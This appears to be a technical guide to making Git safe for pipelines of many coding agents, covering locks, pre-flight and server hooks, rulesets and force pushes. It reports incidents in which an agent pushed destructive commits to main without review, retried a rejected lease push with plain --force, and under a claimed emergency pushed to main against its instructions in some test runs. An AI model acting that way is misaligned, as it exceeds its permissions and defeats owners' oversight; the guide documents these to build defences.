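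Git protects branch pointers in the same way. In its traditional storage format, a command that moves the branch `parser` creates `refs/heads/parser.lock`. Git also collects many pointers in one file called `packed-refs`, and some operations, such as deleting a branch, need a lock on that file. Two agents can therefore need the same lock at the same time even if they work on unrelated branches.

How long Git waits for a lock depends on the file. It normally tries the index lock once and fails if the lock is taken. Haggerty, in *refs*, set the default wait for a single branch pointer to 100 milliseconds and, in a separate change, set the wait for `packed-refs` to one second. The pauses between attempts grow from 1 millisecond to 4, 9, 16 and so on, with some random variation so that two waiting processes don't retry at the same time. This schedule allows about eight attempts at a branch pointer.

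These waits suit a person who occasionally runs two commands at once. A pipeline with 20 agents needs its own longer wait, particularly for the index. It should also set `GIT_OPTIONAL_LOCKS=0` for any program that only monitors the repository. Without that setting, a dashboard that runs `git status` may briefly take the index lock to save refreshed file information, which can make an agent's commit fail.

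### What a leftover lock proves

Git normally removes its lock files when a command exits, even if a signal stops it. It cannot do so after a power failure or a SIGKILL, which ends a process without letting it clean up. Pipelines often use SIGKILL on agents that exceed a time limit, so operators should expect leftover locks. Sending SIGTERM first and allowing a few seconds for cleanup can reduce the number.

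A lock file means that some process created it and has not renamed or deleted it. That process may still be running. `git commit -a` holds the index lock while an editor waits for the commit message and while hooks run, so an hour-old lock can still be in use. The lock is also not evidence that the index is damaged, because Git doesn't change the old index until it renames the lock file over it.

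Until 2026, Git lock files didn't identify their owner. On February 17 of that year, the Git project merged an optional feature that records it, listed in the release notes for version 2.54. As Casaretto (2026) explains in *lockfile*, setting `core.lockfilePid` to true makes Git create a second file, `index~pid.lock`, next to the lock. This file contains the owner's *process ID*, the number the operating system uses to identify a running program. A command that fails to get the lock then reports whether that process is still running. The setting is off by default, and pipelines with several agents on one machine should turn it on.

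The process ID is only a clue to whether the lock is still held. Operating systems reuse these numbers, so a live process with the recorded number may have nothing to do with the lock. Casaretto softened the message from "is held" to "may be held" for this reason. The file also doesn't record the machine, so if two machines or containers share a repository, an owner that is alive on one can look dead from the other.

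Git's lock code (first written by Hamano, 2005, and since extended by others) can report that a lock "appears to be stale" while a process is still using it. Suppose process 4120 dies and leaves behind both `index.lock` and its owner file, `index~pid.lock`, and someone deletes only `index.lock`. Process 5300 then takes the lock but can't record its own number because the old owner file is still there, and Git ignores that failure. A third process finds the lock, reads 4120 from the owner file, sees that no such process exists and reports the lock as stale. Turning the setting off doesn't help, because Git still reads any existing owner file, as Git's *lock file PID info tests* confirm. Anyone who clears a stale lock has to delete the owner file as well, and should delete it first.

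### A rule for foreign locks

A foreign lock is one that another process, agent or person holds. An agent that runs into one should do three things in order:

1. **Wait for a limited time.** Thirty seconds covers nearly all ordinary Git commands. If the lock disappears, the agent runs all its checks again, since the repository has probably changed.
2. **Identify the owner.** The agent reads the owner file if there is one. The pipeline can keep a better record of its own, with the agent's name, the machine, the process ID and the time the process started. The start time distinguishes the original process from a later one with the same number.
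3. **Refuse.** The agent stops, reports the path of the lock and what it knows about the owner, and leaves the file alone.

Git's error message used to advise removing `index.lock` by hand if a process had crashed. A person could check first and then do that, but it is dangerous with several agents, even when they have correctly confirmed that the process that created the lock is gone. Agents A and B might both find the same leftover lock and confirm this. Agent A deletes the file and starts a commit, which creates a new `index.lock`. Agent B, relying on its earlier check, deletes the new file and starts its own commit, which creates a third. When A's command finishes, it renames whatever file is now at `index.lock`, which is B's and may be only half written. The index is then corrupt, or it contains B's changes where A expected its own.

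Deleting any lock older than, say, ten minutes is worse because it skips the check on the owner. Unlike a lease, a Git lock has no agreed time after which its holder must stop.

Stale locks still have to be removed. A single cleanup program can do this safely if it first stops every agent that uses the worktree, then confirms that no Git process is running there. It should touch only what the pipeline created. Claude Code applies this last rule to a different kind of lock, the one `git worktree lock` places on a worktree to prevent its removal. According to Anthropic, a periodic sweep releases locks that Claude Code set for sessions whose processes have exited, but never one that a user set. Before version 2.1.246, however, an outdated session record could cause the sweep for old worktrees to remove one that a user had made.

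### Unfinished operations and other doubtful states

Some Git operations stop partway until someone intervenes, usually because two edits conflict. This can happen during a merge, a rebase, a *cherry-pick*, which copies a commit's edits onto another branch, or a *revert*, which creates a commit that undoes an earlier one. Git stores the progress of each operation in the worktree's private directory. An agent that doesn't check there may complete someone else's half-finished operation with its next commit.

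| Check | State it reads | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Index lock | `index.lock` next to the worktree's index | Another process may be changing the index |
| Rebase | `rebase-merge` directory | Git has replayed only some of the commits |
| Patch-based rebase | `rebase-apply` directory, which `git am` also uses for patches from email | Git has applied only some of the patches |
| Merge | `MERGE_HEAD` | The next commit would complete the merge |
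| Cherry-pick | `CHERRY_PICK_HEAD`; also the `sequencer` directory for a series | The agent's edits would become part of the copied commit |
| Revert | `REVERT_HEAD`; also `sequencer` | The agent's edits would become part of the undo |
| Unmerged files | Index entries that hold several versions of a file | The file may contain both versions and Git's conflict markers |
| Detached HEAD | HEAD, when it names a commit directly | New commits would belong to no branch, and Git may eventually delete them |
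| Unexpected branch | HEAD, compared with the branch the agent started on | The commit would land on the wrong branch |
| Uncommitted work of others | `git status`, leaving out the agent's own files | A commit could include that work, and a stash or rebase could disturb it |
| Shallow clone | `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` | The clone lacks older history, so Git can misjudge what two branches share and a push can revert other people's work |
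| Unusually large deletion | The staged version, compared with the last commit | An empty or outdated index looks like a request to delete files |

When a check finds an unfinished operation, the agent shouldn't abort it automatically. `git rebase --abort` returns the branch to its original state and discards any conflict resolutions the operation's owner has already made. The agent should abort only operations it started, which the pipeline can identify by recording each one when the agent starts it.

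The check for unmerged files is necessary even if the others find no operation in progress. Rappterbook's *Safe Worktrees* describes an accident on March 28, 2026, in a repository where a fleet of agents committed about once a minute while developers worked on the same branch. A development session ran `git pull --rebase` with uncommitted edits. Git stashed the edits, updated the branch and tried to restore them, but left conflict markers in `agents.json`, which held the records of all 136 agents. (Git stashes edits during this command only if a setting or option enables it, although the post calls this automatic.) The rebase had already finished, so a check for rebase directories would probably have found nothing.

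The next program in the fleet couldn't parse the file. It caught the error, fell back on an empty list and wrote that list to the file, which erased every record. Restoring them took most of an afternoon. Two fail-open decisions combined to cause the loss. The fleet wrote to a repository with an unresolved file, and its program treated an unreadable file as empty. One of Rappterbook's later rules risks the same confusion because it requires a crashing worker to submit an empty set of changes. A fail-closed rule would require the worker to submit an explicit failure, so that nobody could mistake a crash for a worker with nothing to report.

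Staging a file marks its conflict as resolved in Git, even if the file still contains conflict markers, so the pipeline should also search staged text for them. `git diff --cached --check` does this, though it also reports stray spaces. A limit on deletions should count lines as well as files. `agents.json` still existed after the accident, so a count of deleted files would have been zero.

### Finding the right path in each worktree

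Many scripts look for an unfinished rebase by testing whether `.git/rebase-merge` exists. In a linked worktree, these scripts report that no rebase is in progress even when one is, because `.git` there is a text file and nothing can exist beneath it. The file points to the worktree's private directory inside the main repository.

In the manual's example, the main repository is at `/path/main` and a linked worktree at `/path/other/test-next`. The paths then come out as follows:

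| Item | Actual location |
|---|---|
| HEAD of the linked worktree | `/path/main/.git/worktrees/test-next/HEAD` |
| Index lock of the linked worktree | `/path/main/.git/worktrees/test-next/index.lock` |
| Branch pointer for `master` | `/path/main/.git/refs/heads/master` |

A script that always looks in `/path/main/.git` reads the main worktree's state, even when it runs in another worktree. It might refuse to write because of a rebase there and overlook one in its own worktree. Git's manual recommends `git rev-parse --git-path`, which returns the correct location for each item. The temporary labels that a complex rebase uses are also private to each worktree, so that Git can run several rebases at once.

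The script should query Git for pointers such as `CHERRY_PICK_HEAD` instead of looking for a file. Repositories that use Git's newer *reftable* format store most pointers together in a different kind of file, so a search for a file named `CHERRY_PICK_HEAD` would find nothing.

### The git-safe-commit case

Checks also have to run at the right moment. *A Safe Commit Wrapper Needs a Real Critical Section* (Bob, 2026), a blog post from April 19, describes two timing mistakes. Several automated sessions shared one working tree and one index, and they committed through `git-safe-commit`, a *wrapper* (a script that runs in place of the ordinary command and adds protections). The wrapper already allowed only one commit at a time, guarded against mass deletions and had tests.

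The wrapper enforced one commit at a time with `flock`, a Linux tool that takes a lock from the operating system, so a crash doesn't leave the lock behind. The first mistake was inspecting the index and the working tree before taking this lock. If another session held the lock, the wrapper could wait for seconds or minutes while other sessions changed files, then commit based on the earlier check.

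Bob moved the checks inside the lock, so the wrapper now waits up to 60 seconds for the lock, inspects the repository and runs `git commit` before releasing it. The lines in the post don't test whether the wrapper obtained the lock. Unless the full script stops on every error, it would continue without the lock after 60 seconds, so a wrapper should explicitly check that it has the lock.

The second mistake involved *prek*, a program that runs a project's commit checks from a Git hook. It temporarily moves unstaged edits out of the working tree and restores them afterwards, which is risky if another session is editing those files. The following could still happen after the first repair:

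1. The wrapper takes the lock and finds the working tree clean.
2. Another session edits a file, which it can do without the lock.
3. Git starts the hook, and prek moves the other session's edit away and later tries to put it back.

Bob added a second check inside the hook. The wrapper sets a variable to indicate that the working tree should be clean, and the hook checks the tree again immediately before starting prek. If the hook finds new changes, it aborts the commit.

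The second check makes the race much less likely but doesn't eliminate it, because another session can still edit a file between that check and prek's first step. To prevent the race, each session could have its own worktree, or the hook could run the project's checks on a separate copy of the staged files without changing the working tree.

The hook in the post also fails open. Two Git commands list the changed and untracked files, and each ends in `|| true`, which discards any error. If a command fails, its list is empty, which the hook treats as a clean working tree. Such a failure is plausible because Bob reports that the final commit in that session hit another bug, in which Git couldn't read a stored object while the hook was running. A similar error could stop the command that looks for changes.

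Bob wrote one *regression test* for each race, a test that fails if somebody reintroduces the fault:

- **A change during the wait.** One process holds the lock while the wrapper waits for it. The test changes a file, releases the lock and confirms that the wrapper aborts.
- **A change before the hook's check.** A special hook changes a file just before it calls the normal hook code. The test confirms that the commit aborts before prek starts.

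These tests are worth copying because they create the exact sequence of events, which a test that runs many commits at once might miss. A third test should make the check itself fail, for instance by replacing `git` with a program that always returns an error, and confirm that the wrapper refuses to commit. This test would have caught the `|| true` problem.

### A pre-flight script

The sketch below combines the checks for a commit. The agent passes in the branch, the full hash of the last commit it saw there, a message and the files to commit. The script needs Bash, `flock` and a recent version of Git.

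Exit code 10 always means that a check or a Git command failed, so the state is unknown. The other codes mean that a check found a specific problem. After code 11 or 12, the agent can try again later, because another process may be busy. The remaining codes require a repair or a person's decision. For code 26, a person can approve an intentional large deletion. The limits of 10 files and 500 lines are arbitrary, and each team should set its own.

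The script stages the agent's files, stores the result as an immutable snapshot, checks that snapshot and then commits it, using low-level Git commands instead of `git commit`. Once the snapshot exists, another session can edit files or change the index without affecting the commit. The script then updates the branch pointer with a compare-and-swap, which fails if the branch has moved. These low-level commands skip the project's commit hooks, so the pipeline has to run those checks on the finished commit. The script protects only agents that use it, so they should have no other way to commit, including ordinary `git commit`.

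```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# safe-commit BRANCH LAST_SEEN_COMMIT MESSAGE FILE...
# File paths start at the top of the repository.
export GIT_OPTIONAL_LOCKS=0    # keeps "git status" from taking the index lock
refuse() { echo "refused, code $1: $2" >&2; exit "$1"; }
failed() { refuse 10 "could not check or prepare $1"; }

[ $# -ge 4 ] || failed "the arguments"
branch=$1 seen=$2 message=$3; shift 3
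mine=() others=()
for f in "$@"; do
  mine+=(":(top,literal)$f"); others+=(":(top,exclude,literal)$f")
done

# Git supplies the paths, so they are right in every worktree.
dir=$(git rev-parse --absolute-git-dir) && [ -r "$dir" ] && [ -x "$dir" ] \
  || failed "the repository"
index=$(git rev-parse --git-path index) || failed "the index path"

# 11: take the pipeline's own lock before any other check.
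exec 9>"$dir/safe-commit.lock" || failed "the commit lock"
flock -w 60 9 || refuse 11 "could not get the commit lock"

# 12: wait up to 30 seconds for a foreign index lock. Never delete it.
for i in {1..30}; do [ -e "$index.lock" ] || break; sleep 1; done
[ ! -e "$index.lock" ] || refuse 12 \
  "$index.lock exists; $(cat "${index}~pid.lock" 2>/dev/null || echo 'owner unknown')"

# 13-15: unfinished operations that Git records as directories.
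for p in 13:rebase-merge 14:rebase-apply 15:sequencer; do
  [ ! -e "$dir/${p#*:}" ] || refuse "${p%%:*}" "unfinished: ${p#*:}"
done

# 16-18: unfinished operations that Git records as pointers.
# Git returns 0 if the pointer exists, 2 if it doesn't, anything else on error.
for p in 16:MERGE_HEAD 17:CHERRY_PICK_HEAD 18:REVERT_HEAD; do
  git show-ref --exists "${p#*:}" 2>/dev/null
  case $? in
    0) refuse "${p%%:*}" "unfinished: ${p#*:}" ;;
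    2) ;;
    *) failed "${p#*:}" ;;
  esac
done

# 19-23: unmerged files, HEAD, branch, last commit, depth of history.
x=$(git diff --name-only --diff-filter=U) || failed "unmerged files"
[ -z "$x" ] || refuse 19 "unmerged files: $x"
x=$(git symbolic-ref -q HEAD)
case $? in 0) ;; 1) refuse 20 "detached HEAD" ;; *) failed "HEAD" ;; esac
[ "$x" = "refs/heads/$branch" ] || refuse 21 "expected $branch, found $x"
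x=$(git rev-parse --verify HEAD) || failed "the last commit"
[ "$x" = "$seen" ] || refuse 22 "$branch has moved to $x"
x=$(git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository) || failed "the history"
[ "$x" = false ] || refuse 23 "shallow clone"

# 24: uncommitted changes outside the agent's own files.
x=$(git status --porcelain --untracked-files=all -- :/ "${others[@]}") \
  || failed "other people's changes"
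[ -z "$x" ] || refuse 24 "changes outside the named files: $x"

# Store the exact content to commit. From here on, check only this snapshot.
git add -- "${mine[@]}" && snapshot=$(git write-tree) || failed "the snapshot"

# 25: files that another session staged after check 24.
x=$(git diff --name-only "$seen" "$snapshot" -- :/ "${others[@]}") \
  || failed "the snapshot's files"
[ -z "$x" ] || refuse 25 "another session staged: $x"

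# 26: large deletions. If the count fails, the comparison fails too.
x=$(git diff --numstat --summary "$seen" "$snapshot") || failed "deletions"
read -r files lines < <(awk '/^ delete /{f++} /^[0-9]/{n+=$2}
  END{print f+0, n+0}' <<<"$x")
[ "$files" -le 10 ] && [ "$lines" -le 500 ] \
  || refuse 26 "deletes $files files and $lines lines"

# 27: create the commit, then move the branch only if it hasn't changed.
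new=$(git commit-tree "$snapshot" -p "$seen" -m "$message") || failed "the commit"
git update-ref "refs/heads/$branch" "$new" "$seen" \
  || refuse 27 "could not move $branch from $seen"
echo "$new"
```

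## Protecting the remote repository

A pre-flight script protects a repository only from the agents that run it. The remote receives every push, whether from an agent, a script or a person, so the most important rules belong there. An agent can force a push past Git's checks on the agent's machine, but according to Git's manual, forcing can't make a remote accept a push that its configuration denies. Local checks are still useful because they reject a bad push sooner.

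### The Karakun incident

In August 2026, a developer described on the blog of the software company Karakun how a coding agent emptied two main branches. The developer had asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to write a script that cleaned up a build configuration file. The script had a bug and produced an invalid file. Claude wrote a test that imported the script, but importing the script ran all of it. The test therefore cloned two real repositories, wrote the broken file into each, committed it and pushed to main.

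Claude noticed the problem when the build failed, and tried to revert the commits using shallow clones that contained only the latest commit. Git reverts a commit by comparing it with its parent. Because the parent was missing, Git treated the commit as if it had created every file in the project, so the revert staged every file for deletion. Claude had used an option that pauses a revert before the commit, which gave it a chance to read the list of deletions, but it committed and pushed the result without looking. Every command reported success, and the push removed 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other.

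Claude then restored both branches from full clones, and no data was permanently lost. One of the deletion commits had also started a production deployment. That build failed, so the hosting service kept serving the previous version of the site, which the developer attributes to luck.

Two weeks later, in another repository, Claude amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push because the remote branch didn't match the local clone's record of it. Claude immediately retried with plain `--force`, without fetching to see what had changed. The push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit, so it did no damage either.

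The pushes that broke and then emptied the main branches were all fast-forwards. Each added a commit to the existing history, so the rule against losing history didn't apply to them. Two checks in the previous section's pre-flight script, for shallow clones and for the number of deletions, would each have blocked the revert, but only if Claude had committed through the script. The first push came from inside a test, where nobody would have thought to call a wrapper. The developer had deliberately left the branches unprotected because these were personal projects with one person pushing.

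### Rules in Git itself

A plain Git server accepts a forced push unless someone configures it to refuse. The setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards` makes it reject any update that would drop commits from a branch, and `receive.denyDeletes` makes it reject deletions. A team needs both, because deleting a branch and creating it again with a different history has the same effect as a force push. An agent can also delete everyone else's branches by running `git push --mirror` from a clone with only `main`, because the command makes the remote's branches match the local ones.

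The two settings apply to every branch in the repository. This is often too strict because they also stop an agent from tidying up its own task branch before anyone else has used it.

*Server-side hooks* allow finer rules. Before it changes anything, the server runs a script called `pre-receive` once for the whole push, and if that script fails, Git updates nothing. The server then runs a second script, `update`, once for each branch or other pointer in the push. It passes the script the pointer's name, its old value and its new one, and as Git's documentation explains, a failure blocks only that pointer. This sketch of an `update` hook protects main and the release branches and leaves the rest alone:

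```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# Git runs this on the server for each pointer: update NAME OLD NEW
name=$1 old=$2 new=$3
refuse() { echo "REFUSED $name: $1"; exit 1; }
[ $# -eq 3 ] || refuse "the hook did not get its three arguments"

# Other branches, such as an agent's own task branch, have no rules here.
case $name in refs/heads/main|refs/heads/release/*) ;; *) exit 0 ;; esac

# Git writes a missing value as all zeros.
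[[ $new =~ ^0+$ ]] && refuse "a push may not delete this branch"
[[ $old =~ ^0+$ ]] && refuse "a push may not create this branch"

git merge-base --is-ancestor "$old" "$new"
case $? in
  0) ;;
  1) refuse "the push would remove commits from the branch" ;;
  *) refuse "the server could not compare the two histories" ;;
esac

gone=$(git diff --name-only --diff-filter=D "$old" "$new") \
  || refuse "the server could not list the deleted files"
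count=$(grep -c . <<<"$gone")
[ "$count" -le 10 ] || refuse "the push deletes $count files"
```

If the server can't compare the histories or count the deletions, the hook refuses the push. The ten-file limit would have blocked both deletion commits in the Karakun case, but it would have let the broken configuration through, because that commit changed only one file in each repository. Only a validator could have found that fault. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks, so a team that moves its repository to a new server has to install them again.

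### Protected branches and rulesets

On its public site, GitHub offers *rulesets* instead of running customers' own hooks. A ruleset is a named list of rules that apply to every branch whose name matches a pattern. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two rules that are on by default in a new ruleset, one against deleting a matching branch and one against force pushes. Neither would have stopped the agent's pushes to main in the Karakun case, because those pushes deleted files without deleting the branch or rewriting history.

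To stop pushes like those, a team has to add a rule. "Require a pull request" blocks any change made outside a pull request, although nobody has to approve the pull request unless the team also requires approval. "Restrict updates" is stricter and lets only accounts with bypass rights push to the branch. The Karakun developer believes that a required pull request would have prevented both accidents, even with automatic merging, because neither change would have passed the tests. That seems right, since the build failed both times.

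When several rulesets cover one branch, all their rules apply, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. If two versions of the same rule differ, the stricter one applies, so adding a ruleset can't loosen an existing one. Push rulesets, a separate type, apply to every push on every branch and can block changes to particular files, such as test definitions that agents should never edit.

Rulesets have a few gaps that are easy to miss:

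- A branch whose name doesn't match the pattern has no protection.
- A ruleset with its status set to "Disabled" stays in the list but does nothing.
- Private repositories on GitHub's free plan can't use rulesets, and push rulesets need a Team plan and a private or internal repository.

None of these gaps produces an error, so the team should test the rules. It can create a scratch branch that the same ruleset covers, try a forbidden push from an agent's account and confirm that GitHub refuses it. The team should repeat the test whenever the rules or the agent's permissions change.

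### Atomic pushes

An agent that changes main and deletes its claim pointer in the same push needs the `--atomic` option. Without it, the agent could delete its claim even though the change to main fails, or change main after another agent has taken over the claim. With `--atomic`, the push fails if the server doesn't support atomic pushes, which is the fail-closed behavior.

A `pre-receive` hook on the server gets the full list of updates in a push, so it can refuse a change to main that comes without the matching update to a claim. The agent still has to use `--atomic`, because one of the updates could fail after the hook approves the push.

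A push can be atomic on only one server. Git can push to a named group of remotes, but it pushes to them one at a time, continues if one fails, and does not allow `--atomic` with a group. A pipeline that keeps copies on two servers should let agents write to only one and have a separate program copy from it to the other.

### An allow-list of remotes

A protected remote can only reject pushes sent to it. It can't stop an agent from pushing private code to the wrong repository, so the pipeline also needs a list of the remotes an agent may push to.

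The list should contain addresses rather than remote names, because anyone who can edit the clone's configuration file can point a name such as `origin` elsewhere. Git also lets a remote have different addresses for fetching and pushing, and it can rewrite addresses for pushes only. `git remote get-url --push origin` returns the push address with these settings applied.

A better place for the list is the network, outside the agent's control. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a *proxy*, a program that all the agent's network traffic must pass through. In NVIDIA's example, the policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. When the agent tries to create a file, the proxy blocks the request and logs the action, the target and the reason.

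Claude Code has a less strict version of the same control. According to Anthropic's documentation, it trusts only the remotes that the repository had when the session started. It also blocks commands that add a remote or change a remote's address, unless the user has named the new one.

### What agents may push by default

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions so that a person doesn't have to. Auto mode blocks force pushes by default. It allows ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including main, but the classifier judges pushes to branches with names like `production` case by case.

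Earlier versions of auto mode blocked direct pushes to main because they bypass pull request review, according to a list of its rules published by the programmer Simon Willison. A team that relied on that rule lost its protection when Anthropic changed the default, even though the team hadn't changed its own settings. Many more sessions now use auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that it became the standard for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026.

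Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, went through a similar change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that held the real GitHub credentials and checked that a session pushed only to its configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy still holds the credentials, but rules on GitHub now determine which branches a session can push to. The proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. These restrictions would also break a claim system built on pointers such as `refs/claims/parser`, because a cloud session couldn't create or delete them.

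GitHub lets its own Copilot cloud agent push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone asked for its help. The agent can't run `git push` directly, and it can't approve or merge its own pull requests. This is a good model for a pipeline with many agents, because each agent can damage only the branch it can write to.

### A separate identity for agents

Branch rules apply to accounts, so an agent that pushes with a person's credentials has that person's rights. The Karakun developer wanted to keep pushing small changes to main, but the server couldn't distinguish those pushes from the agent's, so any block or bypass would have applied to both. Anthropic similarly warns that a branch rule doesn't block a cloud session's push if the connected account can bypass the rule.

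Agents should have a separate account or app, with write access to their own branches and no bypass rights. The agent's machine should hold only that account's credentials, because one leftover maintainer token restores the rights the team took away. In *How I Run Two AI Coding Agents on One Codebase*, Mopathi (2026) sets up his two agents along similar lines, with no authority to integrate changes directly into the protected branch. He also checks each agent's list of changed files against what Git reports.

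A single account shared by all agents is enough to keep them from writing to main. If each agent has its own account, the server can also limit each one to its own branch, and the team can see which agent made a push and revoke its access without stopping the others.

Giving an agent a separate identity can weaken review. Authors normally can't approve their own pull requests, but if an agent opens one under its own name at a developer's request, that developer may be able to approve it without a second person looking at the work. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not letting the person who requested the pull request approve it. Teams that build their own agent accounts have to add that rule themselves.

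### Three kinds of force push

Agents sometimes have good reasons to rewrite a branch, for example after rebasing it. Git has three ways to do so, and they behave differently on this small history:

```
A---B---C     main on the server
 \
  D           main in the agent's clone
```

The agent started from commit A and made commit D. Meanwhile, colleagues pushed B and C, which the agent has never looked at. At first, its clone's record of the remote branch points to A. Then an editor or a script fetches in the background, and the record moves to C. The agent's own branch doesn't change.

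| Command | Record still at A | Record at C after a background fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary push | Refused | Refused |
| `--force` | D replaces C; B and C are lost | D replaces C; B and C are lost |
| `--force-with-lease` | Refused, because the server has C and the record has A | D replaces C; B and C are lost |
| `--force-with-lease --force-if-includes` | Refused | Refused, because the agent's branch has never contained C |
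| `--force-with-lease=main:A` | Refused | Refused, because the server has C and the agent named A |

In the third row, the lease passes after the fetch because the record matches the server, even though D contains neither B nor C. The Karakun developer had assumed this form was safe, but in a test the push discarded two commits.

`--force-if-includes` adds the condition that the remote's latest commit must be in the history of some commit the local branch has pointed to, which Git checks in its log of that branch. A merge or a rebase satisfies this condition, but a fetch alone doesn't. The branch doesn't need to contain the remote's latest commit at the time of the push. If the agent pulls in B and C, then resets its branch to D and forces the push, Git allows it because the branch once contained C.

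The option also does nothing when the agent names the expected commit, as in the last row, or when it leaves out `--force-with-lease`. A pipeline should therefore choose one form, and naming the commit is the stricter one. But if a wrapper looks up the remote branch's current hash just before pushing and uses it as the expected commit, the push can overwrite commits the agent has never seen, just as plain `--force` can.

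All of these checks run on the agent's side, so the server can't distinguish a careful force push from a careless one. It can only allow or refuse all force pushes to a given branch. The sensible policy is to allow them only on branches that belong to a single agent.

### Which pushes each safeguard can see

Besides the server's rules, a team can give the agent written instructions, filter the commands it runs, or install a `pre-push` hook in its clone. Git runs that hook before sending anything, passes it the commits to be pushed and their destination branches, and cancels the push if the hook fails.

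| Safeguard | `git push` typed by the agent | `git push` inside a script that the agent runs | Push from a machine without the local setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Stopped only if the model follows them | Stopped only if the model knows what the script does | Not seen |
| Command filter | Seen | Usually missed, because the filter reads only the command that starts the script | Not seen |
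| Local `pre-push` hook | Seen | Seen | Not seen |
| Server rule | Seen | Seen | Seen |

Instructions can influence only what a model attempts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's instruction file shapes what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code enforces the permission rules. The developer in the Karakun case tested an instruction to change main only through pull requests. The agent obeyed it on a routine task. The developer then told the agent that production was down, the team was blocked and a bad commit on main had to be fixed at once. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed the fix straight to main. Both fixes were correct, and the agent had decided that the emergency justified an exception.

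Filters can catch most commands that look dangerous. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6% when shown the same commands as permission prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and each command was clearly dangerous. In the Karakun case, the agent was running in auto mode and nothing looked dangerous, because importing a file, reverting a commit and pushing are all ordinary steps. A filter can also require a person's approval before each push, but Anthropic notes that such rules match the text of a command. The testers' low catch rate is another reason not to depend on frequent prompts.

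The Karakun developer's hook detects whether a push started in an agent's session, even through several layers of scripts, and doesn't interfere with the developer's own pushes. It also blocks any push that would discard remote commits the branch has never contained, whichever force option the agent chose. With the hook installed, the developer repeated the emergency six times. Each time, the agent pushed its fix to a separate branch and waited for approval. In another 12 runs, the developer tested whether the agent would approve its own push, in some cases after telling it that the developer was on a flight and had given it full authority. The agent never approved its own push, and main remained unchanged.

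As expected, a hook that refuses pushes to main kept main untouched in all 18 runs. The runs tested whether the agent would look for a way around the refusal, but 18 are too few to settle that. If the agent looked for one in one run out of ten, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing no attempt in 18 runs. Local guards can be skipped, so they should never be the only protection for an important branch.

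The developer also replayed the original task five times without any rules, and each time the agent wrote a script that was safe to import. The accident may therefore be rare, but it would still happen regularly with enough agents running, and the server rule takes little work to set up.

### A refusal an agent can act on

The second Karakun incident began when Git correctly refused an operation and reported stale information. An experienced developer would read this as a sign that someone else might have changed the branch, but the agent treated it as an obstacle. To make that mistake less likely, a refusal message should state the reason, the permitted next step, the number of retries allowed and the person to ask.

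```
REFUSED: main-needs-pull-request
Reason:  Agents can't push to main. The server has not changed anything.
Next:    Push the same commit to agent-07/parser and open a pull request.
Retries: 0. The same push will fail again, with or without force.
Ask:     The on-call maintainer, quoting refusal 8841.
```

The message's first line is a fixed code, so the program that runs the agent can react to it without interpreting a sentence. The reason includes the state of the server, because an agent that isn't sure whether its commit landed is likely to push again. The next step has to be something the agent has permission to do. If a person has to decide what happens next, the message should tell the agent to stop, and it shouldn't mention any override.

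On a team's own server, Git passes whatever a hook prints back to the agent, so the hook can supply the whole message. Hosting services write their own, and there the program that runs the agent can add the missing parts. It can start from the status that Git prints for each branch:

| Git's status | What happened | Permitted next step | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rejected`, not a fast-forward | The agent's Git sent nothing, because the remote branch has commits that the agent's branch lacks | Fetch, rebase, run the tests again and push without force | 3 |
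| `rejected`, stale information | The agent's Git sent nothing, because the lease didn't match | Fetch, list the new commits and report them | 0 |
| `remote rejected` | The server refused, usually because of a rule or a hook | Follow the server's message | 0 |
| `remote failure` | The server didn't confirm the update | Fetch and find out whether the commit landed | 0 until the agent knows |

The limit of three is a judgment call. An agent with its own branch should almost never see the first kind of rejection, so even one is worth logging because it suggests that two agents are using the same branch.

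Something other than the agent has to count the retries. Auto mode in Claude Code does this, and hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to take over. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so the agent can look for alternatives for the rest of the run. The program that runs the agent should end the task when the agent reaches the limit, keep its commits on their branch and notify the person named in the message.

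In the two runs where the agent broke the rule, its fix was correct, and a server rule would have delayed it while production was down. A team can shorten the delay by letting urgent pull requests merge as soon as their tests pass and by keeping someone with bypass rights on call.

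## Validating a change before it merges

Server rules control who may write to main and how, but they don't check whether the program still works. Catching a fault like the broken configuration file in the Karakun incident requires a *validator*, such as a test suite or a schema check.

### Six outcomes, one of them a pass

A validator can end in at least six ways, and only one of them is evidence that the change is safe.

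| Outcome | What happened | How a pipeline can mistake it for a pass | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The validator ran all its tests and reported success | | Admit the change if the pass belongs to this exact commit |
| Fail | At least one test failed | A script ignores the error code | Send the report back to the agent |
| Crash | The validator stopped before it finished | The report lists no failures | Retry once, then call a person |
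| Timeout | No verdict arrived in time | The pipeline stops waiting and carries on | Retry once, then treat it as a failure, since the change may contain an endless loop |
| Skipped | A condition told the validator not to run | The system records a skip as a kind of success | Refuse |
| Never started | Nothing triggered the validator | The list of problems is empty | Refuse, and repair the trigger |

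Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. For example, a documentation change may not need a 10-minute test run. The pipeline can instead run a small validator that confirms the change touches only documentation and then returns an explicit pass.

The last outcome is easy to overlook because it produces no error. According to GitHub (2026), a fault stopped certain automatic security and quality scans from starting on new pull requests between 10:28 and 15:04 UTC on April 20, 2026. At the running example's rate of 60 changes an hour, about 276 changes would have arrived in that time. A pipeline that requires a completed scan would have held all of them, while one that blocks only on reported problems would have let them through.

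A passing result must also be for the exact commit the pipeline is about to merge. If an agent pushes another commit while the tests are running, the result applies only to the older one. The pipeline should therefore store each result with the commit's full hash and the validator's version.

### What GitHub counts as a pass

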